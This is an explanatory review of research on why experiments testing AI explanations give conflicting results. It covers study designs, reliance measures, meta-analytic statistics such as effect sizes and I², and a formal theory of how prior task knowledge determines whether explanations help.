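# Why studies of AI explanations disagree: debugging, auditing, prediction and the role of prior knowledge

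## What is tested when people are given AI explanations

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is information shown with a model's output and presented as the reason for it. For example, when a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, the screen might add that the applicant's debts counted most. Explainable AI, the field that designs such displays, grew out of the worry that many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Its proponents expected explanations to help developers notice when a model relies on bad reasons and repair the model, and to help doctors, judges or loan officers learn when to take a model's advice and when to overrule it.

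Since about 2016 researchers have tested these expectations on people, and the results disagree. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts on a manufacturing task saw an AI's prediction either alone or with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks what influenced the prediction. With the heatmap, their median error rate was five times lower. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with online workers and found no reliable difference. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Some of this disagreement arises because the experiments differ in what they show people, which group they compare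 those people with, and what they score.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation in user studies is the feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes how LIME, a method from 2016, produces these scores. LIME samples inputs close to the one being explained, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. The features with large weights become the explanation, such as "debts" and "months in current job" for a loan application. For a text, the display usually highlights words, and for a picture it colours regions (a saliency map). *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) retells a medical case from the original work on LIME, in which a doctor sees which symptoms led to the model's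 diagnosis and then uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust it.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 4,000 dollars more. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with much the same income and debts who failed to repay. Alufaisan and colleagues used a type of rule called an anchor. An anchor for the loan might say that if debts exceed half of income and the applicant has held their job for less than a year, the model refuses, whatever the other details. Reviews classify rules differently. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups anchors with counterfactuals, because an anchor describes the changes that leave the output as it was. *Towards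 Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, puts rules in a catch-all category and has a separate category for concept-based explanations (the model called the picture a kitchen because it contains an oven). A finding about "counterfactual explanations" can therefore be based on different kinds of explanation in different reviews.

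Some explanations are written reasons. Bansal and colleagues needed these for questions from the American law school admission test but found no program that could produce reasonable ones. One of them therefore condensed the answers in a preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now write such reasons on request. For example, a model may label a news story false and give the reason that the official quoted had left office before the date of the supposed speech. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Schmitt and colleagues on disinformation, in which free-text explanations could make non-experts more accurate but led to blind trust when the AI was wrong.

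LIME computes its scores from the model's outputs for altered inputs, whereas a language model generates a written reason the same way it generates any other text, so a fluent reason may not describe what produced the answer. Attributions can also mislead. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that explanations may oversimplify or misrepresent the decision behind them, and a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation.

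### The experiment and its arms

In the usual experiment, each participant judges a series of cases whose true answers the researchers know. The researchers randomly assign participants to groups, or arms. The unaided arm sees only the case, the output-only arm also sees the AI's answer, and the explanation arm sees the case, the answer and an explanation. Most participants are not specialists. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

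Alufaisan and colleagues compared people working unaided, people given an AI's answer, and people given the answer with a rule explaining it. They recruited 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and gave each of them 50 cases after ten practice cases. Half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether a person's income was above a threshold. On the income task, people did better with the AI's answer than unaided (p < 0.01), and better with the answer and rule than unaided (p < 0.001), but the two AI-assisted groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, there were no significant differences among the three groups.

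The income result shows why comparing the explanation arm with the unaided arm cannot isolate the explanation's effect. Participants in the explanation arm get both the AI's answer and the reason for it. The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases, so participants could improve by copying its answers. Without the output-only arm, the researchers would have seen a clear improvement and credited it to the explanation. Only a comparison of the output-only and explanation arms holds the AI's answer constant.

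Much of the early favourable evidence has this weakness. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Participants would have scored about 12 points higher by copying every AI answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that when the AI is much better than the person, a gain may reflect blind trust in the AI rather than a better understanding of it. Comparing explained advice with unexplained advice is more informative, but less common. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) collected 33 comparisons of explained advice with unaided people and only 11 with unexplained advice.

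Even the output-only arm varies between studies. Bansal and colleagues showed participants in this arm the AI's confidence, which is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right, because most systems can easily display it and an explanation should add something to it. Schemmer and colleagues counted the same confidence display as a form of explained advice, which makes it a treatment rather than a baseline. Some studies have no baseline and only compare several explanations with each other. Rong and colleagues warn that one explanation will always come out best in such a comparison, while its benefit over no explanation stays unknown.

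In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. This order lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds after seeing the advice from those who already agreed with it. However, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, people may anchor on their own first answer and engage less with the AI.

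### Three things a study can measure

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that measure people's understanding and found that every quantitative measure concerned one of three things. The task decision boundary is the rule that gives the true answer for each input, in the loan case whether the applicant will repay. The model decision boundary is the rule that gives the model's answer, here whether it will approve the applicant. Model error is the set of cases where the two answers differ. The rules are called boundaries because each can be drawn as a line on a chart where every applicant is a point. One line separates applicants who repay from those who do not, the other separates those the model approves from those it refuses, and the model's errors are the points between the two lines.

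Researchers measure how well people understand the task by the accuracy of their final decisions. To test understanding of the model's rule, they ask people to predict the model's output (called simulation), edit an input until the output changes, or name the features that mattered most. To test understanding of model error, they check whether people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

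When a person sees an AI's answer to a yes/no question, understanding the task is equivalent to recognizing the AI's errors, because if "yes" is wrong, "no" is right. With more options, a person can recognize an error without knowing the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a hypothetical task with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right 10% of the time, with explanations that always let two people tell whether it is right. Both accept the right answers and work out the rest alone. The person who is 80% accurate alone ends at 82%, and the person who is 50% accurate alone ends at 55%, even though both recognize all of the AI's errors.

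The quantity that matters depends on a person's role. According to Chen and colleagues, decision-makers such as doctors, judges and loan officers care most about the task boundary. Developers care most about model error, because they want to change the model's rule where it fails. Auditors need to check whether the model's rule and its errors comply with law and regulation. Among people affected by a decision, a patient mostly wants to know the true diagnosis, while a defendant or a refused applicant wants to know how the model decided and whether it erred, so that they can appeal.

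Two studies can therefore report opposite results without contradicting each other. An explanation may show someone exactly how a model reaches its answers without helping them judge whether those answers are true. Chen and colleagues base a theory of prior knowledge on this gap. Bansal and colleagues likewise caution that how well people guess a model's output can be a misleading guide to how well they make decisions. People's own sense of understanding is an even worse guide. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to raise it but have mixed effects on tested understanding.

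### Reliance and a worked example

In decision studies, overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Bansal and colleagues set complementary performance as the goal for explanations, meaning that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Without explanations, a person follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The person gets 80 cases right, 70 by accepting the AI's right answers and 10 by overruling its wrong ones. With explanations, the person follows 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, and again gets 80 cases right (78 + 2).

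| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 96% |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 90% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

From the same 100 decisions, a researcher who looks at the AI's right answers can report that explanations help people accept good advice, one who measures overreliance will report harm, and one who measures accuracy will report no effect. The person did not achieve complementary performance in either condition, since the AI alone also scores 80. Published studies differ in what they measure. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported the accuracy of decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance.

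The zero change in score also depends on the AI's accuracy, p. With the person's habits from the example, explanations raise the rate of following right answers by 0.10 and the rate of following wrong answers by 0.40, so the expected score changes by 0.10p − 0.40(1 − p) per case. This is zero at p = 0.8. If the AI were right on 90 of the 100 cases, explanations would raise the expected score from 83.75 to 88.75. If it were right on only 60, they would lower the score from 72.5 to 62.5. Two laboratories could therefore observe identical behaviour and publish opposite conclusions because one used a more accurate AI.

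Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer reviews were positive, with help from an AI whose accuracy was set at 84%, close to what people achieve alone. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Although overall accuracy was similar, the highlights for the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

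### A short history

An early paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), introduced LIME and reported that non-experts could use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a faulty one. Between 2018 and 2021, a growing number of studies found no benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose experiments circulated from 2018, found that people were less able to notice a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. Alufaisan and colleagues found that explanations in the form of rules did not help. Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 participants on three tasks and found that explanations helped no more than a confidence score. They also observed that in the earlier studies that reported a benefit, the AI alone would have done better than the person it was helping.

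*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) then surveyed the empirical studies, and Chen and colleagues started from that survey to classify measures of understanding by what each one measures. Rong and colleagues found that about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation or a placebo showed a gain in trust. By 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues and *In Search of Verifiability* had shifted the focus to whether an explanation lets people check the AI's answer.

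Meta-analyses statistically pool the results of many experiments. The first, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, covered nine papers. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested more broadly whether people and AI together beat the better of the two, and found that on average they did not. According to MIT Sloan, their analysis drew on 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Haag's 2026 analysis of 27 papers found that explained advice had a clear advantage over no advice (4,589 participants) and a small one over unexplained advice (7,706 participants). Results still vary between individual studies. Raees and Papangelis counted explanations together with other remedies, such as making people think before they see the advice, and found that the remedy improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

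## The view that chance and weak design produce much of the disagreement

Explanations may have much the same small effect almost everywhere, rather than helping in some settings and doing harm in others. If so, experiments disagree because most are too small to measure that effect. A small experiment can show a gain, a loss or nothing, depending on who happened to take part, and a poorly designed one can show a gain that a better design would not. On this view, the findings are less mixed than they look, and researchers need larger, better-designed experiments more than a theory of when explanations work.

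### A small average effect

The best support for this view comes from meta-analyses. Meta-analysts compare experiments with different tasks using the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means one group scored five points higher on average.

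Haag's 2026 analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured the share of decisions people got right. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who saw only the AI's answer by 0.09. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, 0.09 amounts to about one extra right decision in 100. Schemmer and colleagues had found similar averages in nine articles. In the table below, I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not account for. An article can supply several estimates, one for each explanation it tested.

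| Explained advice compared with | Meta-analysis | Estimates | SMD (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| AI's answer alone | Haag, 2026 | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| No advice | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| No advice | Haag, 2026 | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |

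Two versions of Haag's analysis show how much a conclusion can depend on the amount of data. The earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), pooled 14 papers and estimated an SMD of 0.09 for explanations over the AI's answer alone, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Haag concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. The later version, with 27 articles, produced the same estimate, but the interval no longer included zero, and Haag concluded that explanations improve performance.

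### How one small effect produces scattered verdicts

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 5%. To detect an SMD of d, they then need about this many people in each of two equal groups:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

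The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.09, the formula gives about 1,940 people per group. Haag's 68 comparisons with the AI's answer alone involved 7,706 participants, or about 113 per comparison across both groups.

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each test 100 people with explanations and 100 without, and that the true effect is an SMD of 0.09 in every laboratory. About 93 laboratories will find a significant gain, about 5 will find significant harm, and about 900 will find no significant difference. In roughly 260 laboratories, the group with explanations will score lower. The laboratories that find a significant gain will also overestimate the effect, because with groups of this size an SMD must reach about 0.28 to be significant, about three times the true effect. A reviewer who sorted the papers by their conclusions would call the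 evidence mixed, even though the explanations worked equally well in every laboratory.

Alufaisan and colleagues tested 50 people per group on each task. They say that low statistical power does not explain their failure to find a practically relevant effect, and that participants had room to improve, since nearly all scored well below perfect accuracy. Groups of 50 give 80% power to detect an SMD of 0.56, so the experiment is good evidence against large benefits. But its power to detect an SMD of 0.09, Haag's average, was only about 7%. On the income task, the group with explanations was right 73% of the time and the group with the AI's answer alone 70%. That difference is an SMD of 0.28, three times Haag's average, but it was not statistically significant.

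Significance can also change when someone else analyses the same data. In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explanations with the AI's answer alone, the largest loss was on the reoffending task of Alufaisan and colleagues (SMD −0.55, interval −0.95 to −0.15). The largest gain was in an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people chose insulin doses and 15 of them saw similar past cases (1.36, interval 0.40 to 2.32). Both intervals exclude zero, but neither original article reported a significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs, did report a significant gain from explanations, but in the meta-analysis the interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 1.02). Choices in the analysis can move a result across the significance threshold. Schemmer and colleagues had to work out some standard deviations from published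 standard errors and intervals, and where several explanations shared one control group, they divided that group among them.

Counting significant results is therefore a poor way to measure disagreement. Rong and colleagues found a gain in trust in about half of the relevant studies. A true SMD of 0.28 in every study, with 100 people per group, would also produce a significant result in about half of them. The count is consistent with explanations raising trust only in some settings, but also with explanations raising it by the same amount in all of them.

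Reports of harm are harder to attribute to luck, because significant losses would be very rare if the true effect were 0.09 everywhere. Haag's review includes an investment game by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations sometimes led players to rely on wrong predictions and do worse than players who saw only the predictions. A few such results could be due to chance or poor design, but if studies kept finding harm, that would mean the true effect is negative in some settings.

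### Weak design

Many experiments, whatever their size, cannot show whether explanations help because they lack a suitable control group. Haag searched for suitable studies and found 235 articles that measured people's task performance in an experiment with one of the relevant kinds of explanation. He excluded 82 of them because they had no control group that worked either unaided or with advice that came without an explanation.

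Haag then rated the remaining studies for risk of bias, using a checklist for randomised trials. It covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they dropped eligible participants afterwards, and whether they might have reported results selectively. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The average advantage of explanations over the AI's answer alone was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those raising some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies, and these averages differed significantly (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer significant.

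Some of the published p values do not match their intervals. For the middle group, Haag's table gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.25 with p = 0.02, but an interval that includes zero implies a p value above 0.05, in this case about 0.14. In the comparison with unaided people, the table gives the middle group an interval of −0.08 to 0.81 with p < 0.001, while the text gives p = 0.06. If the intervals are right, only the high-risk group, with just four studies, shows a significant gain over the AI's answer alone.

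The steady rise from low to high risk is also missing from two other analyses. In Haag's 2024 version, the averages for the low, middle and high groups were 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38, so the middle group was lowest. In the 2026 comparison with unaided people, the low-risk studies showed a larger benefit (0.62) than the middle group (0.37), although that difference was not significant. The high-risk studies probably inflate the average a little, but they do not account for the disagreement, because results were about as inconsistent without them (I² = 53%) as with them (I² = 50%).

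Selective publication could also distort the record. If journals preferred positive results, small experiments would be published mainly when they found a large effect by chance, so small published studies would show larger gains than big ones. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it (p = 0.52 in the comparison with the AI's answer alone), possibly because null results on explanations are interesting enough to publish.

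A well-run trial can also give participants too little information. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan and the participant has doubts. Whether to follow the advice depends on how often the AI is right, how many applicants of this kind repay, and what each kind of mistake costs. If the researchers disclose none of this, the participant has to guess. A participant who assumes the AI is right 60% of the time will often overrule it, while one who assumes 90% will mostly follow it. Both may be reasoning well, yet the researchers will record underreliance in the first and overreliance in the second. Researchers can call a decision a mistake only if they know what a rational person with the same information would have done.

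Researchers tell participants different things in different experiments, and sometimes in different groups of the same experiment. Schemmer and colleagues describe a study by Lai and colleagues in which people looked for fake hotel reviews with the help of the AI's answer and highlighted words. One group also received written guidelines and was right 70.5% of the time. Another received the guidelines and was told how accurate the AI was, and it was right 74.0% of the time. Lai and colleagues found no significant differences between the forms of explained advice. But the 3.5-point gap is larger than the one point that explanations add on average, so telling people how accurate the AI is could matter as much as explaining its answers.

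The control group creates a similar problem. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation and Haag does not, so the same group of participants can be a control in one meta-analysis and a treatment in the other. The reviews also describe the findings of Bansal and colleagues differently. Haag reports that explanations improved performance over the AI's advice alone, while Schemmer and colleagues report that they brought no improvement over confidence scores.

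### How much variation chance leaves unexplained

I² is calculated from a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the average, after allowing for its precision. If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would be close to the number of estimates minus one. Haag's comparison with the AI's answer alone has 68 estimates, so chance would give a Q of about 67, but the actual value was 133.5. The excess divided by the total gives the I² of 50%. Chance would almost never produce a Q this large (p < 0.001), so the simplest form of the view, that every estimate reflects the same small effect and differs only by chance, is false for these data.

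A weaker form of this view may still hold. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 estimates, Q dropped to 73.3 and I² to 15%, while the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. He concluded that a few unusual conditions cause most of the variation. If so, the other 63 estimates are compatible with the same small benefit.

But removing extreme results makes any set of results look more consistent, even if the true effects differ. If the estimates were about equally precise and followed a bell curve, removing everything more than two standard deviations from the centre would alone reduce an I² of 50% to about 35%. The actual drop, to 15%, is larger, which supports Haag's claim that a few conditions are unusual. Chance is a poor explanation for those five conditions. They contributed about 60 of the 133.5 points in Q, an average of about 12 each, which puts a typical one about three and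 a half standard errors from the average. Sampling error produces a deviation that large about once in 2,000 estimates. The five may reflect real differences between tasks, faults in the experiments or wrongly recorded data, and these statistics are not enough to determine which.

A low I² is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. I² measures the real differences between studies relative to the noise in each study, so even sizeable differences can produce a low figure when the experiments are small and noisy. For groups as small as those in Haag's analysis, an I² of 15% corresponds to true effects with a standard deviation of roughly 0.08. If the average effect is around 0.10, explanations would then do harm in about one setting in ten. Schemmer and colleagues directly estimated the likely range of true effects in other studies as −0.59 to 0.74, so their small average is a poor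 guide to what to expect in a particular hospital or bank.

The kind of explanation does not appear to account for the remaining variation. In Haag's 2026 analysis, the advantage over the AI's answer alone was 0.11 for feature attributions (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for example-based explanations (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactual ones (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the first is significant on its own, but the three do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). The intervals for example-based and counterfactual explanations are wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm. In the 2024 version, feature attributions had the lowest average of the three.

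### Broader meta-analyses

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. They found no significant difference in how well people and AI did together when the AI explained itself, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the task and to whether the person or the AI is better at it alone. The result is consistent with explanations having a small average effect, but it comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

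A single experiment can strongly influence such a count. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), ten studies that gave participants feedback contributed 98 effect sizes, 36 of them from one article with three tasks. Results from the same experiment share a design and often a group of participants, so they are not independent evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues grouped effect sizes by experiment in their statistical model. Haag divided shared control groups but otherwise treated the 68 estimates as separate. His interval of 0.01 to 0.16 may therefore be too narrow, and a slightly wider interval would include zero.

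The same meta-analysis gives reason to think that results differ between tasks. I², the estimated share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error, was 93.8% when people with AI were compared with people alone and 97.7% when they were compared with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Changing the task can therefore reverse a conclusion even when the rest of the design stays the same. These figures concern AI advice in general, however, so they do not show that the effect of explanations varies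 in the same way.

A later analysis seems to contradict the finding on explanations, but it compares explained advice with no advice, where Haag also found a large benefit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People performed better with AI than without it, by an average effect size of 0.53, and the improvement was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the differences as descriptive. Smaller experiments reported larger effects (p < 0.001), as would be expected if publication were selective, although a method for estimating missing studies did not find any.

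These averages also do not cover all the research that disagrees. Haag excluded 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output, a test that researchers often use as a stand-in for decisions. He excluded 37 more because they did not score decisions as right or wrong, and 19 because participants did not see explanations during the task. This leaves a narrow set of experiments in which people choose an answer while seeing the AI's advice. Low power explains many of the null results in these experiments and some of the apparent conflict. It cannot explain why explanations might help a developer find a fault in a model but fail to help a loan officer decide, because Haag's data include no developers looking for faults.

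## The view that prior knowledge decides whether explanations help

A developer who tests a model usually knows the right answer to each test case, whereas a loan officer cannot know whether an applicant will repay. According to Chen and colleagues, what a person can learn from an explanation depends on this difference. Anyone can learn from an explanation how a model arrives at its outputs, but a person must already know something about the task to judge whether an output is true.

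The idea started as a guess about disappointing experiments. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) distinguished models that emulate a human skill from models that discover new knowledge. They repeated a suggestion from earlier work by Lai, Liu and Tan that people's intuitions on discovery tasks may be too weak for simple explanations to help, and proposed tutorials to strengthen those intuitions. Chen and colleagues, including Tan, turned the guess into a formal argument.

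### Three functions and a person's version of each

Chen and colleagues write the task decision boundary, the model decision boundary and model error as functions f, g and z of an input x. The third follows from the other two:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

A person has an approximation of f, g and z, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. For a loan applicant x, fᴴ(x) is the person's belief about whether the applicant will repay, gᴴ(x) is the person's belief about whether the model will approve the loan, and zᴴ(x) is the person's belief about whether the model is wrong. The closer these beliefs are to f, g and z, the better the person understands.

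The approximations depend on the person's task-specific intuitions, H. For a doctor who reads prostate scans, H includes knowing where the prostate lies and that dark areas may be tumours. H doesn't include the ability to tell red from blue on a heatmap, because that isn't specific to prostate scans. Intuitions in H can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues prefer "intuition" to "belief" because people do not usually count knowledge as belief, and to "prior" because some intuitions come to mind only when a person sees the explanation. For example, someone may never have wondered whether fake hotel reviews name the city more often than real ones until a program highlights the word "Chicago". "Prior knowledge" is still a fair name if it includes things a person knew but had no occasion to use. Such knowledge is hard to measure in advance because asking about the city's name would bring the intuition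 to mind before the experiment begins.

### The causal diagram and the "show" operator

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from the input to the model's output and label it g, the rule that turns the input into the output. They connect the input and the true answer with a dashed line that has no direction, because they do not assume that one causes the other. Arrows run from the true answer and the output to the model's error, since the error is whether the two differ. On the person's side, H shapes fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, which produce the person's beliefs about the case. If the person has only the input and H, nothing else connects those beliefs to the true answer or to the model.

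The diagram does not specify how the person's three beliefs affect each other. A loan officer might conclude that the model was wrong to approve a loan because they believe the applicant will default, or conclude that the applicant will default because they distrust the model. Chen and colleagues settle some of these links with an operator called "show". Showing a variable lets the person see its value, which makes their belief about it correct and removes every other arrow into that belief. For example, if the loan officer sees that the model approved the loan, they no longer have to predict the model's output.

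What the person still has to work out then depends on whether they know the true answers and whether they see the model's output. People know the true answers in emulation tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, but not in discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews.

| | Person does not see the output | Person sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task | Knows the true answer and has to predict the output | Knows both, and so recognises every error |
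| Discovery task | Knows neither | Knows the output and has to judge whether it is true |

Chen and colleagues regard emulation and discovery as the two ends of a spectrum. Where a task falls depends partly on who is doing it, since a radiologist and a layperson can bring very different knowledge to the same scan.

Most studies of AI-assisted decisions belong in the bottom right cell, where we don't know which of the person's beliefs influence the others. If decisions improve, people may have become better at spotting the model's errors, or they may have learned the answers from its outputs. A researcher who concludes that explanations improved decisions by making trust more appropriate is assuming the first without evidence from the experiment.

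### The two theorems

Chen and colleagues define an explanation as something computed from g. LIME and counterfactual methods, for example, work from the model's outputs without using f. Their designers make some assumptions about people in general, such as that nobody can take in thousands of weights at once, but none about what people know about loans or hotels.

Theorem 1 shows that an explanation computed from g alone can improve people's understanding of the model's rule when they do not see the model's output. Chen and colleagues define better understanding as a higher correlation between the output a person predicts and the actual output. In the diagram used for the proof, nothing connects the person to g without an explanation, so their prediction is independent of the output once the input is fixed. An explanation connects the two because it and the output both come from g. For example,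 someone who sees that debts counted heavily against an applicant has a reason to predict a refusal. The result holds for both emulation and discovery tasks.

Theorem 2 covers people who do see the output. For them, an explanation computed from g alone cannot improve understanding of the true answer or of model error beyond what the output already provides. In an emulation task, the person already knows the true answer and can find any model error by comparing it with the output. In a discovery task, the person would need information about f, but the explanation is computed only from the input and g. Once these are fixed, the explanation is independent of the true answer, so it contains no more information about that answer than the model does.

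That leaves a gap in the proof, because the person sees only the model's output for this input and not the whole of g. Chen and colleagues close it by assuming that the output is the best prediction the model can make. Under this assumption, the explanation cannot contain information that would have improved the output. Someone who knows nothing about the task should then follow every output, with or without an explanation.

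In discovery tasks, complementary performance is therefore impossible without some assumption about the person's intuitions, because a person who knows nothing about the task can at best equal the AI by copying it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball", which the alien sees as a string of bits. The alien can learn that the model associates this string with sports, and so predict the model's output for other articles that contain it. But because the alien doesn't know what the word means, as a human reader would, it cannot tell whether the string has anything to do with sports, and so has no idea when the model is wrong.

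Both theorems concern what a person could achieve by using all the available information rationally. They don't guarantee that real people will understand the model better (Theorem 1) or that explanations are harmless (Theorem 2). For example, a display that makes people careless can lower their accuracy without contradicting either theorem.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result for the opposite kind of person, an ideal reasoner who knows the exact statistical relationship between inputs, outputs and true answers. An explanation computed from the input and the output cannot improve this reasoner's decisions, because it contains only information the reasoner already has. If the reasoner has everything the model takes as input, the model's output doesn't help either. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers explanations to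 people is assuming that they fall short of this ideal. Together with Theorem 2, their result suggests that explanations are most useful to people between these extremes, who know enough to use an explanation but not enough to work everything out from the input.

### Judging relevance and mechanism

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of judgement through which prior knowledge can make an explanation useful. In a judgement of relevance, a person considers whether the model used information that bears on the answer. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the explanation highlights race, a judge may decide that race should not count and that the prediction is less reliable. A judgement of mechanism is about whether the model used the information in the right direction. Education is relevant to reoffending, but if more education made the model predict reoffending, the judge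 could object that the relationship runs the other way. In the diagram, both judgements add an arrow from the explanation to H. If the intuitions that the explanation prompts correlate with the model's actual errors, the person gets better at recognising those errors, and in a yes/no task, recognising an error also gives the right answer.

This correlation is a strict condition. In a yes/no task, rejecting the outputs that depend on an irrelevant feature raises accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than half of those cases. Suppose 20 outputs depend on the feature and 12 of them are right. A person who rejects all 20 gets 8 right instead of 12, even though they are correct that the feature has no real connection with the answer. A model learns a spurious signal because the signal predicts the label in the training data, so rejecting the outputs that depend on it will often lower accuracy.

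*In Search of Verifiability* describes the same problem as being right for the wrong reason, and also describes the reverse, in which an output is plausible but wrong. In one example, a model labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are relevant, and praise usually indicates a positive review, so both judgements favour the wrong answer. Fok and Weld, who wrote the paper, agree that a person needs task knowledge to check an output, but doubt that it helps as often as Chen and colleagues hope, because explanations that could reveal errors have rarely produced complementary performance.

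Task knowledge may also help people catch some errors more than others. Lai and colleagues cite a study by Carton and colleagues in which explanations led people to flag fewer harmless comments as toxic but also to miss more toxic ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people find it easier to see that a highlighted phrase is harmless than to find a toxic phrase the model missed. Highlights draw attention to the words the model used, so people may not apply their knowledge to the rest of the comment.

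### Learning something new from an explanation

People can also gain knowledge from an explanation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. Few people would expect this cue, but it works because paid writers invented the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out can use it to judge the next review. In the diagram, the explanation changes H at the next time step.

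This route still requires the reader to know how people write when they invent things. Without that knowledge, the reader could only memorise that the model associates "Chicago" with fakes. Memorising that rule could still help someone who later has to judge reviews without the AI, if the model is accurate. Theorem 2 does not cover that benefit, because it compares an explanation with the model's output on the same case.

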